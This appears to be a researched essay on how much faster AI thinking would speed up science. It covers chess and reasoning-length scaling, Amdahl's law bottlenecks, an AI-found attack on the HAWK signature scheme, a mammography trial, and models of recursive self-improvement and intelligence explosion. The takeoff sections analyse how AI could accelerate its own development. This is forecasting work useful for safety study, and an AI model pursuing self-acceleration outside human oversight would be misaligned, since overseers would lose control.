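| Searches per move | Elo | Elo gained per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
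| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

Every row uses the same network. Searching raised its rating by almost 1,600 points, so the weaker version would hardly ever score against the stronger. In chess, then, more thinking time does improve play, but with diminishing returns. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the difference between the last two gains may not be real, but the drop from 141 points is far too large to be chance.

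The same pattern appears in Fog of War chess, where players see only the squares that their own pieces can move to. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program called Obscuro that played 10,000-game matches against copies of itself with half the thinking time. The copy with more time scored 56.4 per cent when it had an eighth of a second per move against a sixteenth, but only 52.3 per cent when it had four seconds against two. The gain from doubling the thinking time fell from about 45 Elo points to 16. Returns also diminish in ordinary chess, where no pieces are hidden, so the missing information that Hutter points to may not be the cause.

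The historical figure is higher. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) reports that between 1957 and 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo, or about 73 per doubling. But programmers also wrote better chess programs over that period, so faster computers can't account for the whole gain.

Two versions of the chess program Stockfish show how much extra time a weaker program needs to match a better one. *Useful data* reports that version 14 needs about six times as long as version 17 to play equally well when version 17 has a ten-second allowance, and about 16 times as long when version 17 has a minute. The second figure is an estimate, because the tests stopped at eight times, when version 14 was still losing. Extra speed can thus make up for a weaker program, but the longer games required more of it.

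The best chess programs may be approaching the situation in tic-tac-toe, where thinking faster no longer helps. In a computer chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) says that doubling the speed used to gain about 70 Elo and now gains the top programs almost nothing. He gives no data, and another forum member questioned the claim. The choice of test can also hide an improvement. With a minute each, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 Elo in games that began from lopsided positions, but by only 72 from balanced ones, where far more games were drawn.

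### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Language models can show the same diminishing returns as chess programs when they reason for longer before answering. Roughly doubling GPT-6 Astra's time per task raised its score by 9 points from the low effort setting, but by only 2 points from the extra high setting.

Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where this happens and tested nine models on them. In one task, the correct answer was always two. Each question began with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", continued with one to five irrelevant snippets of either mathematics or computer code, and ended by asking how many fruits there were.

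The researchers varied the length of the reasoning either by telling the model how much to reason, for example 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, or by asking each question five times without mentioning length and ranking the answers from shortest to longest. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent with mathematical snippets and to about 80 per cent with code snippets. Its written reasoning often included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

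DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell the most. With five mathematical snippets, it was right in 70 per cent of its shortest answers but only 30 per cent of its longest. However, this happened only when the researchers didn't set the length. A model that has already made a mistake may write more as a result, so the errors may have caused the extra length. The result for Opus 4 is better evidence that long reasoning lowers accuracy, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set the length.

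Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to expose a weakness, so the results don't show how often that weakness matters in ordinary use. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned. OpenAI's o3 did better with longer reasoning on the questions that contained code. When the models had to predict grades, longer reasoning led several of them to rely on misleading clues, but including a few worked examples in the question largely corrected this. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

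Training can change the effect of longer reasoning too. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports experiments on models that answer questions about sound. In a model with no special training, accuracy collapsed as the reasoning grew longer. Ordinary training by reward gave erratic results, with no clear benefit from length. When the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for wasteful reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, at only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning. So even if longer reasoning makes today's model less accurate, it may not have that effect on its successor.

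Instead of reasoning for longer, a model can make many separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63 per cent in 100 attempts and more than 99 per cent in 500. More attempts don't help if the chance per attempt is zero, as it is for the dog. Many copies can make their attempts at once, so this method needs throughput rather than serial speed.

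The gains are often smaller than the formula predicts, because a model's attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance per attempt of solving each problem in one half of a test and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is 1 per cent, but it will never solve more than half of the problems, however many attempts it makes.

Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. The agents that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem had Lean to check every step, but nobody has an equivalent for a business plan or a theory of history. Even a good checker can let through many mistakes. If 1 per cent of attempts are right, and the checker accepts all of those and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about half the answers it accepts will be wrong.

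### Plotting success against thinking time

Researchers can test whether speed would make a particular AI more capable by giving it the same tasks with twice as much thinking time at each step. They can then plot the share of tasks it completes against thinking time. The shape of the curve shows what a faster version of the model would gain.

| Shape of the curve | What more speed gives | Example |
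|---|---|---|
| Rises | Better results by the same deadline | Braun's network, up to 100,000 searches |
| Flattens | The same results, sooner | A perfect tic-tac-toe player |
| Stays at zero | Nothing | A dog learning algebra |
| Falls | Worse results, unless the model stops early | Claude Opus 4 counting fruit |

If the curve gives a success rate of *f*(*t*) after *t* hours of thinking at the model's present speed, then a version *s* times faster has a success rate of *f*(*sT*) by a deadline of *T* hours, because it gets through the equivalent of *sT* hours of thinking. More speed moves the model further along the same curve. If the curve goes flat after ten hours, a version 1,000 times faster reaches its highest success rate in 36 seconds, and running it for the rest of Harris's week doesn't improve that rate.

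A curve can look flat because the test is too easy. A model that already solves 98 per cent of the tasks has almost no room to improve, so the test needs harder tasks. The curve can also look flat because the model didn't use the extra time. Gema and colleagues found that asking for more reasoning produced longer answers, but the link was only modest, so the horizontal axis should show the time or tokens actually used.

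Even if a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, another 100 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Any claim that a model cannot do a task should therefore include the number of attempts.

Plotting skilled people's performance on the same graph also helps. METR found that agents fall behind people as budgets grow, which suggests that on harder work people keep improving after the AI has begun to level off. Where that happens, a faster AI only reaches its limit sooner, and the person still does better in the end.

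The curve is reliable only over the tested range. A million-fold increase in speed is 20 doublings. Braun's measurements with searching cover ten doublings, the Fog of War matches cover six, and the effort settings of GPT-6 Astra cover fewer than three. Predicting what a mind could do at a million times human speed means extending the curve far beyond these measurements, and in all three cases the gains were already shrinking.

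## How far does faster thinking speed up progress?

Research involves much more than thinking. A biologist waits for cells to grow, and a drug company waits to see whether patients recover. Faster thinking doesn't shorten these waits, and any part of the work it doesn't shorten is called a bottleneck. Because of bottlenecks, a forecaster has to convert an AI's speed multiple into a progress multiple, which is how many times faster a field advances with the AI than without it.

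### Amdahl's law

The usual method of conversion comes from computer design. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only as far as that part's share of the running time allows. The same reasoning works for research. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* the speed multiple. If the project used to take a year, the thinking now takes *p*/*s* of a year and everything else still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives the progress multiple:

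S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of thinking (*p*) | Thinking 50 times faster | Thinking 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 34 | 100 |

If thinking makes up a fraction *p* of the work, faster thinking can multiply the pace of progress by at most 1/(1 − *p*). When *p* is 0.9, going from 50 to a million times human speed is a 20,000-fold increase, but it raises the progress multiple only from 8.5 to 10. Even when *p* is 0.99, the same increase only about triples the multiple.

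If thinking takes up 90% of research time (*p* = 0.9), Harris's week yields ten weeks of progress instead of 20,000 years. Even half his figure would require everything other than thinking to take up no more than a millionth of research time, or about 32 seconds a year.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to many AI agents working side by side. The number of agents replaces *s*, and *p* becomes the share of the work they can divide among themselves. The paper also gives the computer scientist John Gustafson's counterpoint that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. A laboratory whose experiments each last three months cannot get a result in a week, but with enough equipment it could run a thousand at once. A field can therefore advance by completing more projects, even though Amdahl's law limits how soon each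 one ends.

### Measuring the share of thinking

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) works through a hypothetical three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological processes that can't be sped up. An AI that did the thinking 100 times faster would cut the project from 36 months to 12.2, making it about three times faster. If robots also did the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. The biological processes would then take up five sixths of the project, compared with a twelfth originally. Thinking would take about a week, so making it another hundred times faster would save only that week.

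The researchers then asked eight senior biomedical scientists about projects they had led. The projects had lasted 72 months on average, with 73 per cent of the time spent on what the researchers classed as cognitive tasks. At that share, faster thinking could make a project at most 3.7 times as fast.

Even this is probably too high, because the cognitive tasks include ethics approval and publication, which consist largely of waiting. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each round. AI reviewers could make the process far quicker, but only if journals agreed to rely on them. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds delays from legal agreements between universities, permission to use protected genetic data, recruitment and visas, and says AI currently improves almost none of these.

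Amdahl's law doesn't account for a research team's ability to move money to whatever is slowing it down. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a team with a fixed budget that spends a third of it on machines. If the machines become infinitely good at their tasks, that third of the work takes no time, and the team becomes 1.5 times faster. The team can then move the money it spent on machines to the remaining tasks, which makes it 1.5 times faster again, or 2.25 times in all. But much of the machine budget pays for microscopes, buildings and materials. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, the team becomes 1.44 times faster.

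In this model, the share of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. AI could not make a field ten times faster until it had taken over about half of the tasks human researchers now do, however well it did them. This result depends on how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. Jones assumes they do so as strongly as in Amdahl's law, and an earlier study he co-wrote, covering hundreds of fields, found this about right for the typical field. That study compared teams of people, so it is only indirect evidence about machines.

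His other evidence is a speedup that has already happened. Inverting one of the large matrices that economists use in statistics would take him his whole life by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. That is several million times faster, a larger speedup than Harris assumes for his machine, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

### Amodei's five limits

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He lists five things that would still limit such an AI.

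| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, very far ahead |
| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
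| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Amodei expects AI to find ways around most of these limits in time, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. He considers only the physical laws absolute. He forecasts that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a progress multiple of about ten.

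He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year, but he is open to the idea that a thousand years could fit into ten. Both would be hundredfold speedups, but he thinks experiments impose a minimum delay rather than taking up a fixed share of the work. Experiments take time, and scientists have to repeat and improve them, so some results will take several years however fast anyone thinks. But a great many such efforts could run in parallel.

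Amodei also gives a reason to think project timetables understate the value of thinking. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and he believes many of these discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A project's timetable leaves out the years before anyone thought of the project. If biology loses much of its time this way, *p* is higher for the field as a whole than for any single project. But biologists spent some of those 25 years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does, and faster thinking would not have saved all of that time.

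Amodei heads a company that sells AI, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, consider it reasonable to discount such forecasts from the heads of AI companies, because they may be too optimistic and because optimism helps them raise money. A critic in the LessWrong forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* argued that Amodei was too cautious, because nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes can't be avoided.

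### Can a fast mind get by with fewer experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares develop this second criticism in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another online supplement to their book. They accept that waiting matters. If two hours of a three-hour shopping trip are spent riding a horse to the shop and back, switching to a car ten times as fast only shortens the trip to 72 minutes. But they argue that a fast thinker can change what it has to wait for. It can look for the answer in old data, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many rough tests at once, or combine several in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building something that will work whichever of its ten best guesses is right.

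In terms of Amdahl's law, the objection is that 1 − *p* isn't fixed. If the AI also makes the rest of the work *r* times shorter, the formula becomes:

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*r* + *p*/*s*)

If an AI thinks 50 times faster than people in a field where *p* is 0.9, its progress multiple is 8.5. Cutting the waiting to a tenth would raise the multiple to 36, whereas speeding up its thinking to a million times human speed instead would raise it only to 10. Once an AI is fast, choosing better experiments speeds up progress far more than thinking even faster does. The multiple would reach Harris's full million only if experiments also became a million times shorter, so that a three-month test took eight seconds.

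Nobody knows how large *r* could become. Yudkowsky and Soares point to the Human Genome Project, whose scientists kept improving their methods and mapped most of the genome in the last two years. The project shows how much a better method can help, but also how long it can take to develop one. It took 13 years instead of the planned 15, which is only about 15 per cent faster.

Their other example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers publicly tested it in 1919 by measuring how the sun bent starlight during an eclipse. But the theory already explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not, so Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a careful thinker could have accepted it without waiting for the eclipse. Such reasoning works where somebody has already collected the right data. Simulations are similarly limited, because a programmer can simulate a cell only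 as accurately as biologists understand it. A fast mind that has used up the existing information has to wait for more, as Hutter described.

### Forethought's century in a decade

Forethought arrives at the same tenfold speed-up as Amodei, a century of progress in ten years, but for all of technology instead of biology alone. Its 2025 argument is about the total amount of research effort, which grows by about 4 per cent a year for humans. The research effort that AI could supply was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year developers needed only a tenth as much computing power to run a model of a given quality and had 2.5 times as much available. Forethought thinks AI will probably match the total effort of human researchers within two decades. It expects AI's effort to grow fivefold a year after that, or about ten million-fold in a decade, even if companies can no longer train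 larger models and AI does not speed up its own development.

Forethought calculates that to fit a century of progress into a decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over that decade. This figure allows for ideas getting harder to find as a field matures, and for researchers partly duplicating one another when they work at the same time. Forethought rounds it up to 1,000 and multiplies by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which makes the requirement 10,000-fold. The forecast growth is a thousand times larger than that.

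The argument needs AI that can do almost all of the thinking in research, trends that continue for years, and no agreement to slow down. Its weakest point is the factor of ten for experiments and equipment, which Forethought calls conservative but does not derive. Multiplying the required research effort by ten assumes that extra thinking can make up for slow experiments. Under Amdahl's law, slow experiments limit the speedup no matter how much thinking is added. If they limit a field to going five times faster, increasing research effort ten-million-fold instead of ten-thousandfold makes no difference.

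Forethought replies that researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best experiments and analysing the results. People could also move from thinking jobs into running experiments, until robots took over. These are good reasons to expect a higher ceiling on the pace of progress than today's timetables imply, but they don't establish how high it is.

Forethought also argues that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest. There might be a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still, as long as mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. Jones disagrees, at least about the economy, because products and services need many kinds of progress at once. Suppose half of all fields go 20 times faster and the other half don't speed up. The ordinary average speedup is 10.5, which would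 mean just over a century of progress in a decade. Under Amdahl's law, which gives slow parts more weight, the average is only 1.9.

The ordinary average works for counting discoveries, and the lower one for anything that depends on all its parts, such as a long and healthy life. Agrawal and colleagues describe a 2026 model by the economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which slow tasks hold back the whole economy. In the model, growth accelerates as machines take over more work, but output is only 4 per cent above its usual path after 20 years and 19 per cent above it after 40. Neither average is enough to predict what would happen in a race, because a country that fears a rival's codebreakers cares about progress in cryptography rather than average progress across fields.

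### A signature scheme broken in 60 hours

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK is a proposed signature scheme meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for an American standard and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic published an attack on it in July 2026.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The one researcher who worked with the model had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly advised on organising the project.

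HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would make an attack possible, but had not established whether anyone could do so. Several copies of the model read the literature, tried ideas and ran calculations. One copy rejected the crucial idea too early, a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. For a small test version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2<sup>64</sup> operations to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended, which would reduce the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

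This case doesn't give a speed multiple, because the reviewers never found the attack and so there is no human time to compare with the 60 hours. Dividing two years by 60 hours gives about 290, but the reviewers didn't work on this one attack for two years without a break. The case does show what happens when nearly all of the work is thinking and calculation. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a much more thorough use of known tools. It was also easy to check, because anyone can run the program against the test version and see within hours whether it recovers the key. If such a test took 3 of the 60 hours, a model that thought faster could have finished up to 20 times sooner.

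The same model also found a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic says the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it is still far too slow to run, so nobody can confirm it that way. The model took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. An infinitely fast model would therefore have cut the total from about five weeks to four. The two researchers were not cryptographers, so specialists might have checked it sooner. Green suggests that computer-checked proofs can help, but experts would often still have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one.

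### A trial that took almost five years

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI helps radiologists find breast cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish clinics randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sorted the X-rays by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk X-rays and two read the high-risk ones.

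Radiologists using the AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 per cent without it, and raised no more false alarms. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next appointment or within two years. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. Chance could easily explain the difference, but the result was enough to show that the AI method was not appreciably worse, which the trial had set out to establish.

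The trial had to be large because interval cancers are rare. With a tenth as many women, each group would have had only eight or nine cases. It also had to be long, because the last women to join needed two years of follow-up. Enrolment took 20 months before that and publication came about 14 months after, for a total of 58 months. If an AI had done all the analysis, writing and reviewing in an instant, the trial would have taken 44 months, which is 1.3 times as fast. If the clinics had also screened every woman on the first day, only the two years of follow-up would remain, and the trial would have been 2.4 times as fast.

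Yudkowsky and Soares would suggest looking for a quicker test, and the researchers had one in earlier analyses of the same trial. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that in these analyses, the AI reduced the work of reading X-rays by 44 per cent and increased the number of cancers detected by 29 per cent. But detecting more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer will appear later, so the researchers still had to wait. Long-term outcomes take even longer to measure, and the trial did not assess them, as a breast radiologist pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026).

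Amodei argues that trials are slow mostly because the treatments they test barely work, and that a large effect shows up sooner. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. A trial could likewise detect the benefit of a much better screening system with fewer women, but it would still have to wait two years for a cancer that takes two years to appear.

### Taking one field's share for all of progress

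Forecasters often take the *p* of one field and apply it to progress in general. Enthusiasts tend to choose examples from mathematics, software and codebreaking, where *p* is close to 1, while sceptics tend to choose drug trials and power stations. The mistake is easy to spot when a forecast gives a single multiple for "science" or "technology" and all its examples are of one kind. The cases below have very different limits.

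| Work | Share that instant thinking would remove | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on weakened AES, including the checking | about 20% | 1.25 times |
| Swedish mammography trial | 24% | 1.3 times |
| Civil aviation | 30% | 1.4 times |
| Three-year biomedical project | 67% | 3 times |
| Attack on HAWK, if testing took 3 of the 60 hours | 95% | 20 times |

The figure for aviation is a guess by Duraisamy (2025) in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. He points out that airlines would still have to retrain pilots and replace fleets worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but adds that even a speedup of 1.4 times, with a modest gain in fuel efficiency, would transform the industry.

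The two attacks show that *p* can differ greatly even within one field. It also differs between stages of the same work. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a company that used AI to find a drug candidate for a lung disease in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. This speedup of more than three times covers only the work before human trials, so patients won't necessarily get the drug three times sooner.

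A better way to estimate the speedup is to take a recent project in the field, list its stages with their dates, and subtract the time that instant thinking would have saved. The speedup is the project's original length divided by the time that remains. The next step is to ask which of the remaining stages could run at the same time, and which a better experiment could replace. AI research needs its own estimate because its experiments run on computers and its results can make the next round of thinking faster.

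## Does AI research speed itself up?

A better AI can help researchers build the next AI sooner, and that one can help them more. When AI systems do the research themselves, the loop is called recursive self-improvement. The race argument relies on this loop, because a lead of a few months is worth far more if the leader's progress keeps accelerating. Evidence from inside one leading laboratory now indicates that AI speeds up AI research. It is harder to tell whether each round of improvement will come faster than the one before.

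### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's four years

In Good's 1965 argument, each machine designs a better one, but Good doesn't specify how much better. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some test designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, with each gain half as large as the last. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. A post by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, compares Good's claim with the history of computer chess, where exponential improvements in computing power and algorithms produced only a nearly linear rise in ratings.

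The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff modeled the idea mathematically in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). He imagined people spending a fixed sum each year on machines that did computer research. As the research made computing cheaper, the same sum would buy more machine researchers, who would make computing cheaper still. On his assumptions, growth would become infinite at a definite date, which he called the "infinity point".

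Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known version in a 1996 essay, whose opening lines appear in Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. He began from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, and asked what would happen once AIs were doing the research. The first doubling takes them two years. They then run twice as fast, so they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months:

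2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never passes four years, however many doublings the series includes. Twenty doublings would bring the machines to Harris's million-fold speed, and the twentieth would take two minutes. The series leaves out every bottleneck, since the AIs would have to design a new chip, manufacture it and move themselves onto it in those two minutes.

The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, two years of subjective time. If each doubling instead took 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the calendar times would be 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years. If each took twice as much work, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and every doubling would take two calendar years. If each took three times as much, progress would slow down even though the researchers kept getting faster.

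Yudkowsky later examined a weaker loop in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from ten years in the future, and rejected the idea that chips would then improve ten times as fast, because the engineers would have better tools but the same brains. His 1996 series requires the researchers to run on the machines they are improving.

### When each doubling is harder than the last

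Forethought and others have replaced Yudkowsky's assumption with a number, *r*, that measures the returns to research. They apply it to software alone, with the supply of chips held fixed, because AI can rewrite software much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. Software counts as twice as good when the same chips can do twice as much research with it. If each doubling of all the research done so far brings *r* doublings of software quality, the time for each doubling follows in a few steps:

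1. To double software quality, the total research done so far has to grow by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>.
2. Each doubling therefore needs 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much new research as the one before.
3. After each doubling, AI researchers on the same chips get through twice as much research a month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> ÷ 2, or 2<sup>(1/*r*) − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before.

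When *r* is 0.7, for example, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much research as the one before. The AIs work only twice as fast, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Second doubling | Ten doublings |
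|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 8.5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 10.7 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16.2 months | 53 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1. Yudkowsky's series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, would require an infinite *r*.

The pace of progress depends on the initial speed-up as well as on whether *r* is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models this speed-up, which is how much faster software improves when AI first takes over the research. If the jump were large enough to cut the first doubling from a year to a month, ten doublings would take about four and a half years even with *r* at 0.7, nearly as fast as with *r* at 2 and a first doubling of a year. A forecaster who shows only that *r* is below 1 has ruled out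 endless acceleration, but not a burst of fast progress.

The model's third main quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which exist because no program can get unlimited work out of a fixed number of chips. Delays also limit the pace of improvement. If developers must spend three months training a new AI before they can use an improvement, generations will be at least three months apart, and a compulsory waiting period would have the same effect. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added training time to its own model, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

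### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Researchers estimate *r* from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of total research input. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every year. If research input doubled every 1.2 years, *r* is 1.2. If it doubled every 0.7 years, *r* is 0.7. That six-month difference in doubling time switches the forecast from acceleration to slowdown, and nobody measures research input precisely. One analyst might count the people who publish papers and another might add up salaries, but neither method shows how many people worked on the improvement in question.

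Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025; R&D means research and development) concluded from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought acknowledges that this paper and its later model both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

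A later essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found suggestive but very uncertain evidence that *r* is above 1. It criticised the data as weak and the statistical models as badly specified, and called for targeted experiments. A commenter doubted that more estimates of this kind would help, and proposed studying the tasks AI would have to take over, such as learning from few examples, to see what stops AI from doing them.

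Even with perfect records, *r* would be hard to estimate because AI researchers' computing power grew along with their numbers. If some of the improvement came from larger experiments, attributing all of it to the researchers makes the estimate of *r* too high for a world in which the number of chips stays fixed.

### Can more thinking make up for limited computing power?

AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, which takes chips as well as ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input can replace another. Enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress, however much thinking the AIs do.

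A standard formula shows how much depends on this number. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *C* the amount of computing power, both relative to today, and suppose they are equally important at the start. The pace of research is then:

*R* = (½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*C*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

| σ | Pace of research with a million times the labour and the same chips |
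|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 times today's |
| 0.8 | 14 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| Close to 0 | No change |

When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. Aschenbrenner expects a million-fold increase in research effort to speed up research about tenfold, which corresponds to a σ just under 0.8. A sceptic who expects the speed only to double therefore disagrees with him only about how far σ is below 1.

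Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for frontier AI research and got opposite answers from two models. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so software could keep improving without more chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing amount of computing power needed for experiments at the scale of the best current systems, σ is close to zero. For example, if a laboratory has ten times as many chips as before but its full-size training runs also need ten times as many, it can run no more full-size experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they plan randomised trials to measure σ directly.

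Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power experiments need. If a new method trains a model of the same quality with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many tests. This assumes researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality. If they have to try an idea on the largest model the company can train, each test will take up the whole data centre however efficient the software becomes. The disagreement therefore depends on how often results from small models hold for large ones.

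An October 2026 paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines when AI labour can replace human labour. It distinguishes two effects of better AI: each chip does more research, and fewer tasks need a person. In its model, research tasks depend on one another, so making the automated ones more efficient brings diminishing gains while other tasks still need people. Halving the share of work that only people can do would double the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law, so gains in capability can matter more to the feedback loop than gains in speed or throughput.

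Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* supports each side in part. It says that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, but that progress depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments the company can run at once and how fast. It also predicts that if AI took over the whole process, the pace would depend on the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods.

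### Trials, code counts and staff estimates

The most careful measurements come from randomised trials, which randomly assign whether a developer may use AI on a given task. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster.

That result is now too old to describe current tools. In August 2025 METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026 it said the data were unreliable, because a growing number of developers refused to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the speed-up.

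Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Alphabet has said that AI writes about half of new code at Google. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

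When AI writes 80 per cent of a company's code, the company becomes less than five times faster, because writing code is only part of the work. Suppose an engineer spends 40 per cent of her week writing code, and AI takes over four fifths of that. This frees 32 per cent of her week, so she works about 1.5 times as fast. If checking the AI's code takes up half the time she saved, she is only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. METR's *Notes* also describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard test.

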